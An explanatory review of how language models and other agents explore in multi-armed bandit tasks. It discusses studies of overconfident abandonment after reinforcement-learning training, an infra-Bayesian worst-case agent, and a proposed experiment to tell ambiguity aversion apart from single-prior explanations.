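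Rahn and colleagues conclude that the models explicitly represent uncertainty about their decisions, which is different from representing a range of probabilities for a button's payoff. Entropy fell quickly during each run, so the weights were largest in early rounds, and the vector may partly encode just that the history is still short. Either way, the results show that the evidence in the prompt did not by itself force the model to commit. They don't distinguish ambiguity aversion from overconfidence, because reducing either would make the model try the neglected button more often.

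### Training on bandits

Training can make exploration worse while improving the average reward. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained four versions of Qwen2.5-7B on five-armed bandits. One learned from worked examples of UCB calculations. The other three used reinforcement learning over 50 rounds, with a reward based on the chosen arm's payoff, on its true average, or on matching UCB's choice.

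The table gives results from 64 test runs of 300 rounds each. A suffix failure here is a run in which the agent never chose the best arm from round 150 onwards.

| Agent | Average reward | Best arm chosen | Suffix failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 1.01 | 71.7% | 25.0% |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 78.5% | 0% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 4.7% |
| Before training | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0% |
| Worked UCB examples | 1.05 | 81.3% | 6.2% |
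| Reward: payoff | 1.01 | 79.8% | 4.7% |
| Reward: true average | 1.01 | 81.1% | 6.2% |
| Reward: matching UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 9.4% |

All four trained versions earned more reward than the original model and had more suffix failures, although the counts are small (9.4% is six runs out of 64). The original model avoided suffix failures by continuing to spread its choices, which kept its reward low.

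The version trained to match UCB shows how the failures arise. Its written reasoning almost always used the formula

average reward + C · √(log(n + 1) / n),

where n is the number of times it has tried the arm. Ordinary UCB has the logarithm of the total number of rounds on top, so an arm's bonus keeps growing while the agent ignores it. Suppose an arm averages −0.2 after one try, and another averages 0.5 after 200. With C = 0.5, the neglected arm has a UCB score of 0.99 at round 300, against 0.58 for the other, so UCB tries it again. Under the learned formula its score stays at 0.22, and the agent never returns.

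Late in a run, UCB mostly picks the arm with the highest average, so a greedy choice usually earns the training reward. Chen and colleagues attribute overconfident abandonment to this imbalance between greedy and exploratory choices, and to the difficulty of linking an early exploratory choice to its later benefit. Beliefs about unknown odds play no part in this process. The experiment shows one way to produce overconfident abandonment, but not that the same process caused it in commercial models.

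### An agent built to hold a set

For comparison, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that does use a set of probabilities. It is built on infra-Bayesianism, a decision theory from AI safety research. The agent keeps a set of hypotheses, each combining a probability distribution with an offset, and picks the policy with the highest worst-case value. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent adds the value of those histories to the offset, so that a plan that was best beforehand remains best afterwards.

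In the first test, the agent knows only that arm 1 gives a reward between 30% and 70% of the time and arm 2 between 40% and 80%. It always plays arm 2 because that arm has the better worst case (0.4 rather than 0.3). It loses at most 0.3 per round compared with the better arm, whereas an agent that always played arm 1 could lose 0.5.

The agent keeps playing arm 2 even if arm 1 repeatedly gives higher rewards, because an unknown and possibly hostile mechanism resets the chances every round, so past results give no information about the next one. In an ordinary bandit the chances stay fixed, and ignoring past results would be a mistake. The choice of arm 2 also doesn't show that the agent uses a set of probabilities. As Aryal and colleagues point out, a uniform prior over the allowed range also picks arm 2, because its average is 0.6 against 0.5 for arm 1.

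The agent does learn in a second test, in which one arm pays 70% of the time and the other 30%. Some worlds are safe, but in risky ones the better-paying arm occasionally loses 1,000. The agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm pays more, but none to whether the world is risky. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always take the option with the highest expected value.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
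|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

In safe worlds, each choice of the worse arm adds 0.4 to the regret, so a regret of 39.6 means 99 such choices. The agent learns which arm gives more reward and then avoids it in case it is the trap. A Bayesian who expects risk behaves almost identically in the mostly risky worlds, so even here one pessimistic prior can reproduce the choices of an agent with a set of probabilities.

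### The paired-arm test on a language model

No published study appears to have offered a language model one arm with a known chance of winning and two with unknown chances that sum to 1. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) trained agents on pairs of arms whose chances sum to 1, but the agents were not language models. DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 faced such pairs in the reversal task, where the two planets' chances of winning were either 80% and 20% or 50% each, but the task had no third option with a known chance. The urn question in *Sparks of Rationality* included an option with a known chance but paid only for red.

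The table shows what each explanation predicts for an agent's first choice. B and C are opposites, and in the last column the agent has only one choice to make.

| Explanation | B against A at 50%, two rounds | B and C against A at 49%, one round |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic single prior, B at 0.2 | A | C |
| Short sight with an even prior | either | B or C |
| Overconfidence after few results, even prior | B | B or C |
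| Maxmin, B between 0.2 and 0.8 | A | A |

If a model took A in both columns, that would be the first evidence from a bandit task against every single-prior explanation. The urn test's precautions against suspicion, label habits and reactions to the word "unknown" would apply here too. The experimenter should also show the model ten results from B, eight of them failures, and check that it then picks C over B. If it doesn't, it has not understood that the arms are opposites, and avoiding both would not be evidence of its attitude to ambiguity.
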